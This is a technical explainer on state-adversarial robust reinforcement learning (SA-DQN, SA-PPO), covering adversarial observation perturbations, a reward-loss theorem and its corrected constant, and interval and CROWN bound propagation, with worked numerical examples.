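# Policy-regularization losses from bound propagation in SA-DQN and SA-PPO

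## What goes wrong when an agent sees a slightly altered observation?

SA-DQN and SA-PPO are methods for training reinforcement-learning agents so that small errors in what an agent observes do not change what it does. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced both. SA stands for "state-adversarial". Each method adds one term to the loss of a widely used training algorithm, where the loss is the quantity that training minimizes. SA-DQN builds on DQN, which suits agents with a short list of possible actions, such as joystick moves in a video game. SA-PPO builds on PPO, which also suits agents with continuous actions, such as the torques on a robot's joints.

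### How the agents learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action and collects a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's policy, here a neural network, maps an observation to an action or to a probability distribution over actions. One complete run, such as a game of Pong, is an episode. The return is the sum of rewards over the episode, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step where the theory needs it. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value.

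Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues introduced the deep Q-network (DQN) in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). They trained a separate network for each of seven Atari 2600 games, using only the screen and the score, and beat earlier methods on six of the games and a human expert on three. The network takes in the last four frames, shrunk to 84 × 84 grey pixels, and has one output for each action the game allows (between 4 and 18). Each output is a Q-value, the return the network predicts for taking that action now and acting well afterwards. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, except for occasional random moves to explore. The same design was used for every game, but the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on one game could not play another well.

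Nobody knows the true Q-values in advance, so the network learns from the gap between two of its own predictions, the temporal-difference error. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, collects reward r and arrives in state s′. The prediction for s should then match the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in s′, and training shrinks the squared difference:

( r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )²

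where the maximum runs over all actions a′. If the network predicted 2.0, the reward was 1 and the best next Q-value is 1.5, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 1.5 = 2.485, and training nudges the prediction upwards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two devices that keep this process stable. The algorithm stores past transitions in a replay buffer and trains on random draws from it, so that consecutive updates don't all come from the same stretch of play. It also computes the target with a frozen copy of the network, refreshed from time to time. The target still depends on the network's own weights, and Mnih and colleagues contrast this with supervised learning, where the labels stay fixed from the start.

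DQN needs a finite list of actions to compare. For continuous control the usual choice is proximal policy optimization, or PPO, from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. In their robot experiments the network outputs the mean of a Gaussian distribution over actions, and the agent draws its action from that distribution. After collecting a batch of experience, PPO estimates an advantage for each action taken, meaning how much better things went than the agent could expect from that state. It also computes a ratio, the probability of the action under the updated policy divided by its probability under the old one. Maximizing ratio × advantage makes good actions likelier and bad ones rarer, but on its own it permits huge, destructive updates. PPO therefore maximizes

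min( ratio × advantage, clipped ratio × advantage )

where the clipped ratio cannot leave the interval from 0.8 to 1.2. Once a good action has become 20% likelier than before, pushing it further gains nothing. The clipping matters a great deal in practice. On seven tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it.

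### What an adversary may change

Image classifiers can change their answer when an image is altered too slightly for a person to notice. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* that trained agents have the same weakness. They attacked agents trained on four Atari games with three algorithms, including DQN, and changed each pixel by at most 0.001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. In many cases the agent lost at least half its score. A change that small disappears when the image is stored in 8-bit format, whose brightness steps are 1/255, or about 0.004.

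Two definitions make "slightly altered" exact. The perturbation radius ε is the most by which any single coordinate of the observation may change. The perturbation set B(s) contains all observations within radius ε of the true one in every coordinate:

B(s) = { ŝ : |ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i }

Mathematicians call this an ℓ∞ ball, though it is shaped like a box centred on the true observation. Here ε always means the radius, although the same letter often denotes DQN's exploration rate and PPO's clipping constant. For Atari games, Zhang and colleagues scale pixels to the range from 0 to 1 and set ε = 1/255, so a pixel of brightness 0.500 may appear as anything from 0.496 to 0.504, and every pixel may shift at once. A robot's observation mixes quantities such as joint angles and velocities, so a single radius in raw units would make little sense. The researchers therefore apply the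 radius to normalized states, in which each reading is rescaled by its typical spread. For SA-PPO, they use a radius of 0.05 for the two-legged Walker2d and 0.075 for the one-legged Hopper and for Humanoid.

The alteration changes what the agent sees but not the true state of the environment. Zhang and colleagues model this with the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). In a standard Markov decision process, the current state and action determine the probabilities of what comes next. An SA-MDP adds an adversary that replaces the true state s with some ŝ in the set B(s). The agent picks its action from ŝ, but what happens next depends on that action and s. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car with an error in its GPS position, which plans a route from the wrong starting point and hits a wall. The adversary can represent a real attacker or the worst case of sensor noise.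 This differs from the older problem of altered physics, such as a heavier limb or a slippery floor, where the environment itself changes.

How does an attacker find a harmful ŝ among so many? The common tool is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Against a DQN agent it works like this:

1. Record the action a* that the agent prefers on the true observation.
2. Convert the Q-values into probabilities and define a loss that grows as the probability of a* falls.
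3. Compute the slope of that loss with respect to every pixel, and move each pixel by ε/K in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Repeat K times. The moves add up to at most ε per pixel, so the result stays inside B(s).

With K = 1 this is the fast gradient sign method, the cheap attack that Huang and colleagues used.

Simple arithmetic shows why such small changes are enough. An 84 × 84 frame has 7,056 pixels. Suppose a Q-value were a weighted sum of them, with weights of 0.1 or −0.1. Shifting every pixel by 1/255 in the direction its weight favours changes the sum by 7,056 × 0.1 / 255, or about 2.8. Shifting every pixel by the same amount in random directions typically changes it by only about 0.03, because the shifts largely cancel. Real networks are not linear, but aimed changes still affect them more than random ones. On Pong, Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks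 on deep policies*, found gradient-based changes at least an order of magnitude more effective than random noise. Ten steps of PGD at ε = 1/255 are enough to take an ordinary DQN agent from a perfect +21 at Pong to −21, the worst possible score. However, PGD only searches for harmful changes, so its failure to find one does not prove that none exists.

### Measuring how far a policy moves

To discourage changes of action, a training method must measure how much the policy's output has shifted. Two measures recur in this work. For example, a two-action policy might go up with probability 0.7 and down with probability 0.3 on the true observation, but choose each with probability 0.5 on the altered one.

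The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Here it is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2.

The KL divergence weighs the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of each action by the first distribution:

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.236 − 0.153 ≈ 0.082

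Swapping the two distributions changes the KL divergence to 0.087, so it isn't strictly a distance. It also has no upper bound. If the altered observation cut the chance of going up from 0.99 to 0.01, the total variation distance would be 0.98 and the KL divergence about 4.5.

Total variation is the more natural measure for theory, but KL divergence is more practical for PPO because it has a simple formula for Gaussians. By a standard inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. In the first example this bound is 0.203, very close to the true value of 0.2. In the second it is 1.5, which is uninformative because total variation never exceeds 1.

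### Training on attacked observations

By 2020 several groups had tried to defend agents with adversarial training, in which the learner trains on attacked inputs as well as clean ones. This was an established defence for image classifiers, and the survey *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists a series of attempts to apply it to agents.

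Early results from training agents on attacked frames were mixed. Kos and Song continued training a Pong agent while attacking every frame with the fast gradient sign method. The agent learned to withstand that attack, even at strengths not used in training. But when they mapped its preferred action across the inputs around a single frame, the map was still fragmented, if anything more so than before. They warned that slower and stronger attacks might still work.

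In *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) attacked DQN agents on Breakout and Pong with a radius of 0.004, starting when training had nearly converged, and varied the share of observations attacked. With 20% or 40% attacked, the agents' scores fell and then recovered. With 80% or 100%, they had not recovered by the end of the experiment. Behzadan and Munir suggest that agents recover only once the replay buffer holds enough attacked experience for random draws to reflect it. The agents that recovered resisted attacks better, but Zhang and colleagues report that the method raised the Pong score under attack only from −21 to −5. *Analysis and Improvement of Adversarial Training in DQN Agents With Adversarially-Guided Exploration* (2019) added that existing techniques needed an inefficiently large amount of experience.

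Fischer, Stalder and colleagues (2019) reported in *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that adversarial training can degrade a Q-network so much that it fails to learn the game. They therefore kept attacks away from the Q-network and trained a second "student" network on attacked frames to copy its choices. On the game Freeway, four steps of PGD cut an ordinary DQN agent's score from 33 to 0, while the student's fell from 29.3 to 27.9. The student's loss in score without attacks varied by game. On Bank Heist it scored 113 without an attack, about half the ordinary agent's 222. The student learns by treating the Q-network's chosen action as a label, and Zhang and colleagues found it unclear how to extend that to continuous actions.

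When Zhang and colleagues tried plain adversarial training, the agents often performed poorly both with and without attacks. A Pong agent trained with attacks on half its frames averaged 10.1 in undisturbed play, compared with 21 for an ordinary agent, and still fell to −21 under PGD. The damage was greater for PPO, where a Hopper agent trained with attacks on half its steps earned an average reward of 174 without any perturbation, compared with 3,168 for an ordinary agent.

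A method that works for classifiers does so badly here partly because an agent has no correct label to train towards. A photograph of a cat keeps the label "cat" when someone alters the pixels, so training can pull the classifier's prediction for the altered photograph back towards that label. For an agent, the nearest substitute is the action its own network currently prefers, which may well be a poor one early in training. The temporal-difference formula suggests a further problem, at least for DQN. If an attacked observation enters the replay buffer as the next state s′, the maximum over its Q-values gives a distorted target, and later updates pass the distortion back to the states that led there.

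An agent also gathers its own training data. Mnih and colleagues give an example: when an agent's best action switches from moving left to moving right, its training samples also shift from the left side to the right, which can create a feedback loop. An attack during training therefore affects later inputs as well as the one it alters, because the agent's action determines which inputs it receives next.

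The same dependence makes attacks on a finished agent more damaging. A classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next, but an agent that moves its paddle the wrong way in Pong may miss the ball, and everything it sees afterwards is different. An attacker can exploit this by choosing when to attack. Kos and Song attacked only frames where the agent's own estimate of its future reward was high, about 120 per episode, and did far more harm than with about 125 attacks spaced evenly through the game. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, describe guarantees as substantially harder to obtain for agents than for classifiers, because an agent makes a sequence of decisions rather than a single prediction.

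SA-DQN and SA-PPO let the agent gather experience from unaltered observations and add a penalty to the training loss. The penalty grows with the largest change in the agent's action that any observation in B(s) could cause. Bound propagation computes a guaranteed upper limit on that change by carrying limits on the input through the network layer by layer, and training lowers this upper limit.

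## Why should steadier actions protect an agent's reward?

The penalty in SA-DQN and SA-PPO acts on the agent's actions, but its users care about reward. Some changes of action have no effect on reward, while others lose the game. Zhang and colleagues connect actions to reward in their Theorem 5, which shows that an adversary can lower the agent's return by at most a fixed multiple of the largest shift in action probabilities that any allowed change to an observation can cause.

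### The theorem

Write π(·|s) for the probabilities that the policy π gives to each action when the agent observes s. Let V(s) be the average return from state s in undisturbed play, and Ṽ(s) the average return from s under the worst adversary. For a fixed policy, finding the worst adversary is itself an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. The adversary's "action" is its choice of ŝ from B(s), and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Theorem 5 states that

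max [ V(s) − Ṽ(s) ] ≤ α × max TV( π(·|s), π(·|ŝ) )

where TV is the total variation distance. The maximum on the left runs over all states s, and the one on the right over all states s and all observations ŝ in B(s). The constant, as Zhang and colleagues published it, is

α = 2 × [ 1 + γ/(1−γ)² ] × R

where R is the largest reward, in absolute size, that a single step can bring. This constant depends on the task and the discount factor but not on the policy, so training can't lower it. What training can lower is the total variation distance, and that is the reason for the penalty.

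### The proof, and a missing factor

The proof begins by treating the attack as a change of policy. If the adversary shows the agent ν(s) whenever the true state is s, the agent behaves exactly like an undisturbed agent with policy π′(·|s) = π(·|ν(s)), because the environment moves on from the true state in both cases. The damage done by the attack is therefore the difference in return between π and π′ in an ordinary Markov decision process.

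A bound on that difference already existed. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, had derived one for another purpose, to limit how much harm a single training update could do. Their bound uses an average over the states that the original policy visits, in which the state at step t has weight (1−γ)γᵗ. The factor 1−γ makes the weights add up to 1. In the special case that Zhang and colleagues need, the bound is

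V(π) − V(π′) ≤ (action cost)/(1−γ) + drift

The reward loss from changed actions is the average reward the agent would lose per step if it kept visiting its usual states but took the attacked actions there. For example, moving a probability of 0.2 from an action worth +1 to an action worth −1 lowers the expected reward by 0.4. In general, if rewards lie between −R and R, the reward loss at a state is at most 2R times the total variation distance between the normal and attacked action distributions. The average reward loss is therefore at most 2R times the average of this distance over the agent's usual states.

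The drift allows for the fact that the agent does not keep visiting its usual states. A wrong action leads somewhere else, and the rewards there may be worse for a long time. This part is at most 2γR/(1−γ)² times the average total variation. Adding the two parts gives

2R/(1−γ) + 2γR/(1−γ)² = 2R × (1 − γ + γ)/(1−γ)² = 2R/(1−γ)²

The published constant is smaller than this one. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, traced the discrepancy to the action cost, which Zhang and colleagues had not divided by 1−γ. The division is needed because the action cost is an average per step, while the return adds up many steps. With γ = 0.99 the discount weights add up to 100, so the action cost must be multiplied by 100. For rewards between −1 and 1, the correction only raises the constant from 19,802 to 20,000 at that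 discount factor. The error is proportionally largest at γ = 0.5, where the correction raises the constant from 6 to 8.

Andam and colleagues also replaced the maximum over states on the right-hand side with the average over visited states. The proof above requires only the average, which Zhang and colleagues loosened to a maximum in their last step.

The corrected result was already available for imitation learning, in which an agent learns by copying an expert's choices. Xu, Li and Yu (2019) proved in *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* that the agent's return differs from the expert's by at most 2R/(1−γ)² times the average total variation between their policies. An agent under attack is in effect an imperfect copy of the same agent without the attack, so the same inequality applies.

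### How large the bound is

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, every return lies between −100 and 100, so two returns can't differ by more than 200. The corrected bound is 20,000 times the total variation, so it adds information only when the total variation is below 0.01. A policy that goes up with probability 0.70 on the true observation and 0.69 on an altered one already reaches that limit.

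For an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, the total variation at any one state is either 0 or 1, because the altered observation either changes the action or doesn't. If the bound uses the maximum over states, a single state where the action can flip raises it to 20,000. If it uses the average instead, and the adversary can flip the action in 0.1% of visited states, weighted by the discount, the loss is at most 20. At 1%, the bound is 200, which is again uninformative.

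So the theorem gives a reason to keep the total variation small, but it doesn't certify a return for a typical trained agent. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that it does, and they consider a "certified reward" impossible for most reinforcement-learning tasks because the dynamics and rewards are too complex. The clear exception is an agent whose action provably cannot change at any step it takes, since it then loses no reward, whatever the constant.

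### Does the horizon have to count twice?

The bound is so large because it contains the square of 1/(1−γ). This quantity, often called the effective horizon, is roughly the number of steps that matter to the return, and here it is 100. A NeurIPS reviewer of Zhang and colleagues' paper asked whether γ/(1−γ)² in the constant could be replaced by γ/(1−γ), which would make the bound grow in proportion to the horizon instead of its square.

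The reviewer's version of the bound, with a constant of 200, does not hold without further assumptions. Suppose a robot on a ledge earns 1 for every step it stays there. If it steps off, it earns −1 on that step and on every step afterwards. Undisturbed, it never steps off, and its return is 100. Now suppose that at every step an attacker shows it an observation that makes it step off with probability 0.001, so the total variation is 0.001. The average return falls to 81.8, a loss of 18.2. The corrected bound allows a loss of 20. The reviewer's version allows a loss of only 0.2, and the actual loss is 91 times that.

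This example shows both horizons in the bound. The robot has about 100 chances to make the mistake, and each mistake spoils about 100 later steps. The example also shows that the correction by Andam and colleagues fixes a real, though small, error. If the chance of stepping off is 0.00001, the loss is 0.1998, which exceeds the limit of 0.1980 given by the published constant but stays within the corrected limit of 0.2.

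Earlier research on imitation learning described this effect. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) cites a sequence-prediction example in which a predictor learns to produce each output from the correct previous one. In use, it has to rely on its own previous output, so one mistake can spoil the outputs that follow. With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the predictor would make 0.1 mistakes on average if each mistake were separate, but the formula for this example gives an average of 4.7.

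Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, also concluded that the square is unavoidable in the worst case, using a single-decision example. The agent chooses once between a state that pays 1 per step forever and a state that pays −1. The expert chooses well with probability 0.90 and the copy with probability 0.85. At γ = 0.99, their returns differ by 9.9. The total variation at the one decision is 0.05, but the starting state has only 1% of the discount weight, so the average is 0.0005 and the bound is 10, very close to the actual difference. With a maximum over states in place of the average, the bound would be 1,000, so the second change that Andam and colleagues made tightens the bound far more than the corrected constant does.

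These worst cases all depend on mistakes with lasting effects, but in many tasks the agent can recover. In Pong, for example, the agent loses a point when it misses the ball, and then play restarts. The reward lost for a given total variation may therefore be far below the bound, which doesn't account for recovery. The theorem also treats every change of action as equally bad. Some later training losses address this weakness by taking each action's value into account.

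### A three-state example

A policy can be perfectly steady and still perform poorly. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an environment that has three states, S1, S2 and S3, and two actions. Action 1 keeps the agent in its current state, and action 2 moves it from S1 to S2, S2 to S3, or S3 back to S1. The agent earns 1 for leaving S1 and for staying in S2 or S3, and nothing otherwise. The adversary can make any state look like any other.

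The best ordinary policy moves on from S1 and stays in S2 or S3. It earns a reward of 1 at every step, for a return of 100, but under attack it earns nothing. Whenever the agent is in S1, the adversary shows it S2, so it stays in S1, where staying gives no reward. If the agent starts in S2 or S3, the adversary shows it S1, so it moves on without reward until it reaches S1 and gets stuck.

A policy that ignores the observation and flips a coin earns 50. The adversary can't reduce this, because the action probabilities are the same whatever the agent sees. The total variation is 0, and Theorem 5 correctly gives a loss of 0.

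Policies in between give up some return without an adversary for a higher return under attack. Suppose that, with probability 0.9, the agent picks the action that is rewarded in the state it observes. Without an adversary, its return is 90. An adversary can always show it a state where the opposite action is rewarded, which cuts its chance of reward at each step to 10% and its return to 10.

| Policy | Undisturbed return from S1, S2, S3 | Return under the worst attack |
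|---|---|---|
| Always the rewarding action | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Rewarding action with probability 0.9 | 90, 90, 90 | 10, 10, 10 |
| Coin flip | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |
| Always stay | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
| Always move on | 33.67, 33.00, 33.33 | 33.67, 33.00, 33.33 |

For the first three policies, the loss under attack is exactly 100 times the total variation. The corrected bound is 200 times that loss, so this environment is much milder than the ledge.

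Zhang and colleagues use the same example to prove two further results about SA-MDPs. One is that an SA-MDP may have no deterministic policy that is at least as good as every random one, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process always has one. Six of the eight deterministic policies in the example respond differently to different states and fall to 0 under attack. The other two are the constant policies in the table, and neither matches the coin flip from every starting state. One NeurIPS reviewer found the value of randomness unsurprising because the agent and the adversary are playing a zero-sum game, in which hiding one's move often helps.

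The example also has no optimal policy, meaning one that does best from every state. To earn 100 from S2 and S3, the agent must always stay when it sees either of them. To earn anything from S1, it must sometimes move on when it sees S1, but then the adversary can show S1 while the agent is in S2 and make it lose the 100. The designer therefore has to decide which starting states matter more. This is partly why Zhang and colleagues limit how much reward a policy can lose instead of searching for the best policy under attack.

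The penalty therefore can't be used alone in training. The theorem limits the gap between the undisturbed return and the attacked return, and an agent can close that gap by ignoring its observations. A good return under attack requires both a high undisturbed return and a small gap, so training keeps the ordinary loss, which pushes the agent to use its observations, and adds the penalty to make its actions steadier.

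### When neighbouring states need different actions

Another reviewer asked about tasks in which the right action changes sharply between nearby states. The penalty would seem to substantially harm ordinary performance in these tasks, since it pushes the policy towards similar actions on both sides of that change.

In some tasks, a policy cannot be both steady and correct. For example, suppose the observation is a row of zeros and ones, and the right action depends on whether the number of ones is odd. Changing any single digit changes the right action. If the adversary may change one digit, a policy that is always right is therefore as unsteady as possible. Making it steady everywhere would leave it right only about half the time.

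Part of this harm comes from the adversary and would remain under any training method. If two true states lie within 2ε of each other in every coordinate, their perturbation sets overlap, and the adversary can show the agent the same observation in both. An agent that acts on the current observation alone must then use the same action probabilities in both states. If the states need different actions, its probabilities of acting correctly in them add up to at most 1. An agent that remembers earlier observations might still tell the states apart, and Zhang and colleagues suggest history-dependent policies as future work.

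The penalty does cause the rest of the harm, because the agent loses reward by acting more steadily even when nobody attacks it. The size of this loss depends on the task and the radius. On Atari, when a bright ball moves on a dark background, some pixels change by far more than ε = 1/255, so two game positions that need different moves will rarely fall within each other's perturbation sets. The objection is stronger for robots. Hopper's radius is 7.5% of the typical spread of each reading, and the right torque could plausibly change within that distance around the moment the foot touches the ground.

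### From the theorem to a loss

Theorem 5 is still some way from something a computer can minimize. Total variation is hard to compute for most distributions over continuous actions, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with the KL divergence. The standard inequality already mentioned, known as Pinsker's inequality, justifies the replacement:

TV(p, q) ≤ √( KL(p, q) / 2 )

By Pinsker's inequality, a total variation of x between two distributions requires a KL divergence of at least 2x², so lowering the KL divergence also lowers the limit on total variation. The two sides of the inequality are nearly equal for a small shift away from an even choice between two actions. For example, moving from probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4 is a total variation of 0.1, and the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old is 0.0201, just above the minimum of 2 × 0.1² = 0.02.

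Achiam and colleagues had already taken this step from total variation to KL divergence for averages. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a set of square roots is never more than the square root of the average, so the average total variation is at most √(average KL / 2). The bound on the return still holds, but it is no easier to satisfy. At γ = 0.99, it adds information only if the average KL divergence is below 0.0002.

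SA-PPO uses this replacement. SA-DQN instead uses a hinge loss on the Q-values, because its total variation is always 0 or 1, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow.

The maximum over all states is also impractical for training, because nobody can list every state of a robot and a maximum would let a single state determine each update. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a sum over the states in the sampled experience, which they describe as more practical and easier to optimize. Their theorem does not cover this replacement, because the average over sampled states can be small even when the total variation is large in a state the agent never sampled. The version by Andam and colleagues covers it, at least in outline, because it needs only the average over the states the policy visits.

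Even then the sum does not exactly match the theorem's average, because the average gives later steps less weight and the sum counts every sampled state equally. The samples also come from the policy before the current update, while the theorem's average is over states visited by the new policy. Andam and colleagues account for this second mismatch by adding 2α times the average total variation between the old and new policies to the bound. Neither SA-PPO nor their own methods minimize that term directly; both rely on PPO's clipping to keep successive policies close. With α = 20,000, a total variation of only 0.01 between the two policies would add 400 to the bound, twice the largest possible difference.

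The constant isn't used in practice either. Achiam and colleagues found that the penalties from their theory are so large when γ is close to 1 that each training step would be tiny, so they replaced the penalty with a limit on the KL divergence per update. Andam and colleagues observe that earlier robust methods generally leave such constants out of the training loss, because the constants can put too much weight on robustness at the expense of learning the task. SA-DQN and SA-PPO multiply the penalty by a weight κ that the researcher chooses by experiment.

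The remaining maximum is over the observations in B(s). If training relied on a search such as PGD, it could lower the penalty at the observations the search finds but miss one where the penalty is higher. A guaranteed upper bound prevents this because the true worst case cannot exceed it.

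## How can a network's outputs be bounded for every observation in a small box?

Even a long gradient search can miss a harmful observation. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. PGD with 200 steps and 10 random restarts, allowed to change each pixel by up to 0.1, failed to make the network misclassify an image of an eight. An exhaustive search then found an allowed change that made the network classify the image as a two.

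Exact methods are too slow for training. Finding a network's true worst case is NP-complete, so every known exact method can become extremely slow as the network grows. Gowal and colleagues used an exact solver to test finished classifiers, with a limit of ten minutes per image, but SA-DQN would have to solve the problem for each of the 32 observations in every training update.

Bound propagation solves an easier problem whose answer is never below the true worst case. The exact problem is difficult only because of the activation functions between the network's linear layers. The typical one is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Its graph is a bent line, and in the exact problem each neuron's input and output must form a point on that line. A convex relaxation allows the point to be anywhere in a simple region containing the line, such as a rectangle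 or a triangle. Allowing more values cannot lower the maximum, so the relaxed problem's maximum is an upper bound on the true one.

A very small Q-network is enough to show the calculations. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two actions:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

Q-left = h₁ + h₂

Q-right = 2h₁ + 0.5h₂

The true observation is (0.6, 0.5), so h₁ is 0.1 and h₂ is 1.1. Q-left is 1.2 and Q-right is 0.75, so the agent goes left, and Q-right minus Q-left is −0.45. With ε = 0.1, the adversary may show any x₁ from 0.5 to 0.7 and any x₂ from 0.4 to 0.6. If Q-right minus Q-left stays below 0 throughout that box, no allowed change can make the agent go right.

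### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) carries a lower and an upper limit for every neuron through the network, one layer at a time. For a linear layer it is convenient to describe each interval by its centre and its radius, which is half its width. If the layer has weights W and constants b, then

new centre = W × old centre + b

new radius = |W| × old radius

where |W| contains the same weights without their minus signs. The signs drop out because the adversary can push each input in whichever direction its weight favours, so all the contributions to the radius add up.

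In the example, the sums x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ have centres 0.1 and 1.1. Both have radius 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so their intervals are [−0.1, 0.3] and [0.9, 1.3]. A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so IBP applies it to both ends of each interval. The hidden neurons then lie in [0, 0.3] and [0.9, 1.3]. The same rule works for other increasing activation functions, such as tanh.

After one more linear layer, Q-left lies between 0.9 and 1.6 and Q-right between 0.45 and 1.25. By these intervals, Q-right could exceed Q-left by at most 1.25 − 0.9 = 0.35. Because this upper limit is positive, the calculation doesn't rule out a successful attack, but it doesn't prove that one exists.

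The limit is so loose because it combines situations that can't occur together. Q-right reaches 1.25 only if h₁ is 0.3 and h₂ is 1.3, while Q-left falls to 0.9 only if h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 0.9. Yet both Q-values come from the same two hidden neurons. The remedy is to subtract the output weights before applying the intervals:

Q-right − Q-left = h₁ − 0.5h₂ ≤ 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.9 = −0.15

The limit is now negative, which proves that the agent keeps going left. This step takes almost no computation. Gowal and colleagues measured a small but consistent benefit from it in classifiers. SA-DQN likewise bounds the differences between Q-values rather than the Q-values themselves.

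There is still some slack. For h₁ to be 0.3, x₁ must be 0.7, but for h₂ to be 0.9, x₁ must be 0.5.

### Why the intervals widen with depth

An interval gives the range of a single neuron and says nothing about how that neuron moves together with its neighbours. The lost information makes the limits looser at every layer. Take the two sums from the example and average them:

½(x₁ − x₂) + ½(x₁ + x₂) = x₁

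The result is x₁, which has a radius of 0.1. IBP starts from two sums of radius 0.2 and computes ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.2, twice the true radius. If a network repeated this pair of layers ten times, its output would still equal its input, but IBP would overstate the radius by a factor of 1,024.

Linear layers can widen an interval a great deal, while ReLUs never widen it and often shorten it by cutting off its negative part. In the Atari network that Zhang and colleagues used for SA-DQN, each neuron in the second convolutional layer adds up 4 × 4 × 32 = 512 weighted inputs, and each neuron in the third adds up 3 × 3 × 64 = 576. If the weights had an average absolute value of 0.01, the intervals would widen by a factor of about 5 in one layer and nearly 6 in the next, or 29 in total, before the ReLUs shortened any of them. The actual effect of an attack needn't grow nearly that fast, because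 no single change to the image pushes every neuron in its worst direction at once.

### Backward linear bounds

The bounds are tighter if the calculation tracks how each neuron depends on the input. CROWN, a method that uses backward linear bounds, does this by replacing every ReLU with straight lines and working back from the output to the observation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) describe it in detail in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, and several of them later developed SA-DQN and SA-PPO.

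Suppose the input z to a ReLU lies between l and u. If l is positive, the ReLU passes z on unchanged, and if u is negative, the output is always 0. Neither case needs an approximation. If the sign is uncertain, the graph of the ReLU has a bend somewhere in the interval, and two lines enclose it:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) × (z − l)

The upper line joins the ends of the graph, rising from 0 at z = l to u at z = u. The lower line is valid for any slope α from 0 to 1. CROWN sets α to 1 if u > |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the lines.

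In the example, h₂ is always positive, so it equals x₁ + x₂. The sign of x₁ − x₂ is uncertain, with l = −0.1 and u = 0.3. The upper line has slope 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, which gives h₁ ≤ 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.075. The rest is substitution:

1. Start from the difference to be bounded, h₁ − 0.5h₂.
2. Replace each hidden neuron by a line. Since h₁ has a positive weight, an upper limit on the difference needs its upper line. An uncertain neuron with a negative weight would need its lower line.
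3. Collect the terms: 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.075 − 0.5(x₁ + x₂) = 0.25x₁ − 1.25x₂ + 0.075.
4. Choose the worst corner of the box, x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.4. The limit is 0.175 − 0.5 + 0.075 = −0.25.

In a deeper network, steps 2 and 3 repeat for each layer. The bounds are tighter than IBP's because x₁ appears in step 3 once with a positive weight and once with a negative weight, so most of its effect cancels before the size of the box enters the calculation.

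The upper bound is exact here, because the network computes a difference of 0.3 − 0.55 = −0.25 when the adversary shows it (0.7, 0.4). This is partly luck, since at this corner h₁ is at an end of its interval, where the upper line touches the ReLU. The lower bound is slightly loose because the lines leave a gap. The same procedure gives −0.65, but the smallest difference the network can produce is −0.60.

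### Using a bound as a loss

Training lowers the upper limit by gradient descent, which requires the limit's gradient with respect to every weight. Both methods calculate the limit from the weights using multiplications, additions, absolute values and choices between two lines, so software that computes gradients for a normal forward pass can also compute this one. The gradient is undefined only where a choice switches from one line to the other, as it is at the bend of any ReLU.

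For example, let w be the weight of h₁ in Q-right, which is now 2. Near that value, the backward limit is 0.3(w − 1) − 0.55, so reducing w to 1.9 lowers the limit from −0.25 to −0.28. The difference at the true observation falls only from −0.45 to −0.46, because h₁ is 0.1 there and 0.3 at the worst corner. A gradient step on the limit therefore makes the largest changes to the weights that matter in the worst case. Changing a weight in the first layer would also move l, u and the slope of the upper line, and the gradient includes all these effects.

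Training can also make the limits more accurate. Gowal and colleagues used IBP to train a toy network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons. At first its intervals were far wider than the range of outputs that allowed changes could produce, but they tightened during training. The researchers then compared IBP with their exact solver on larger image classifiers, using verified error, the share of test images for which a method can't rule out a wrong answer. For handwritten digits (MNIST) at ε = 0.3, the verified error was 8.21% with IBP and 8.05% with the exact solver. The gap was larger for small colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) at ε = 2/255, with 55.88% for IBP and 49.98% for the exact solver.

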